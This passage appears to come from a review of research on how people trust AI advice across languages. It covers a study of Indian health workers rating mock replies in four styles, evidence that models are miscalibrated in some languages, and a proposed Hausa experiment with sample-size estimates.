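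The researchers showed them mock conversations in four styles. One gave neutral information, one cited what most local health workers did, one told a story about a named colleague, and one quoted Health Department guidelines. Half the replies were wrong. For each reply, the health worker said whether she would follow the advice. The researchers then calculated

calibrated trust = share of right advice followed − share of wrong advice followed

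Despite its name, this score measures discrimination, or how well people tell good advice from bad. Someone who follows 90% of right advice and 80% of wrong advice scores only 10 points, the difference between the two rates.

The health workers liked the stories best, but the stories also led them to follow wrong advice more often. They liked the official style least, yet it made them more likely to question advice that seemed inconsistent. Both effects were stronger in difficult situations, such as when a family opposed a hospital birth. A developer who chose the style users preferred would therefore have made errors harder to catch.

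The experiment did not vary how confident the advice sounded, so it can't show whether a phrase such as "I'm not sure" would have helped. Each combination of style and difficulty also included only about 15 wrong replies. The participants are more like the people miscalibration might harm than online volunteers are, but Hindi has far more text online than most Indian languages.

Adding a chart of the model's confidence may not be enough. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026) describes an earlier study in which Indian health workers widely misread even simple visual explanations of an AI's diagnoses.

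Experience in one language can also affect trust in another. In *Mind the Gap!* (2025), bilingual people wrote persuasive texts with an AI assistant that worked worse in Spanish than in English. Those who started with the Spanish version later relied less on the English one. If trust also carries over in the other direction, someone who learns that a model is reliable in English may trust it too much in a language it handles badly.

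### The missing experiments

None of these user experiments involved a language with as little online text as Yoruba or Hausa. None showed speakers of different languages real answers and confidence scores, then measured whether correcting the scores changed how many wrong answers they accepted. The evidence that models are miscalibrated in a language and the evidence about how people respond to confidence therefore come from different groups of people, and usually from different tasks.

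*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) describes a design that researchers could adapt. Participants answer yes-or-no questions and state how sure they are. They can then revise their answers after seeing nothing new, a model's answer, or the answer with the model's stated confidence. A Hausa version could add a fourth group that sees confidence corrected with labelled Hausa answers, and a fifth that sees it as a phrase instead of a number.

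Such a study would need about 385 decisions on wrong answers in each group to detect a drop from 50% to 40% in the share of wrong answers that people accept. It would need more if each person made several decisions. The Rajasthan study had about 122 decisions on wrong answers, spread over four styles.
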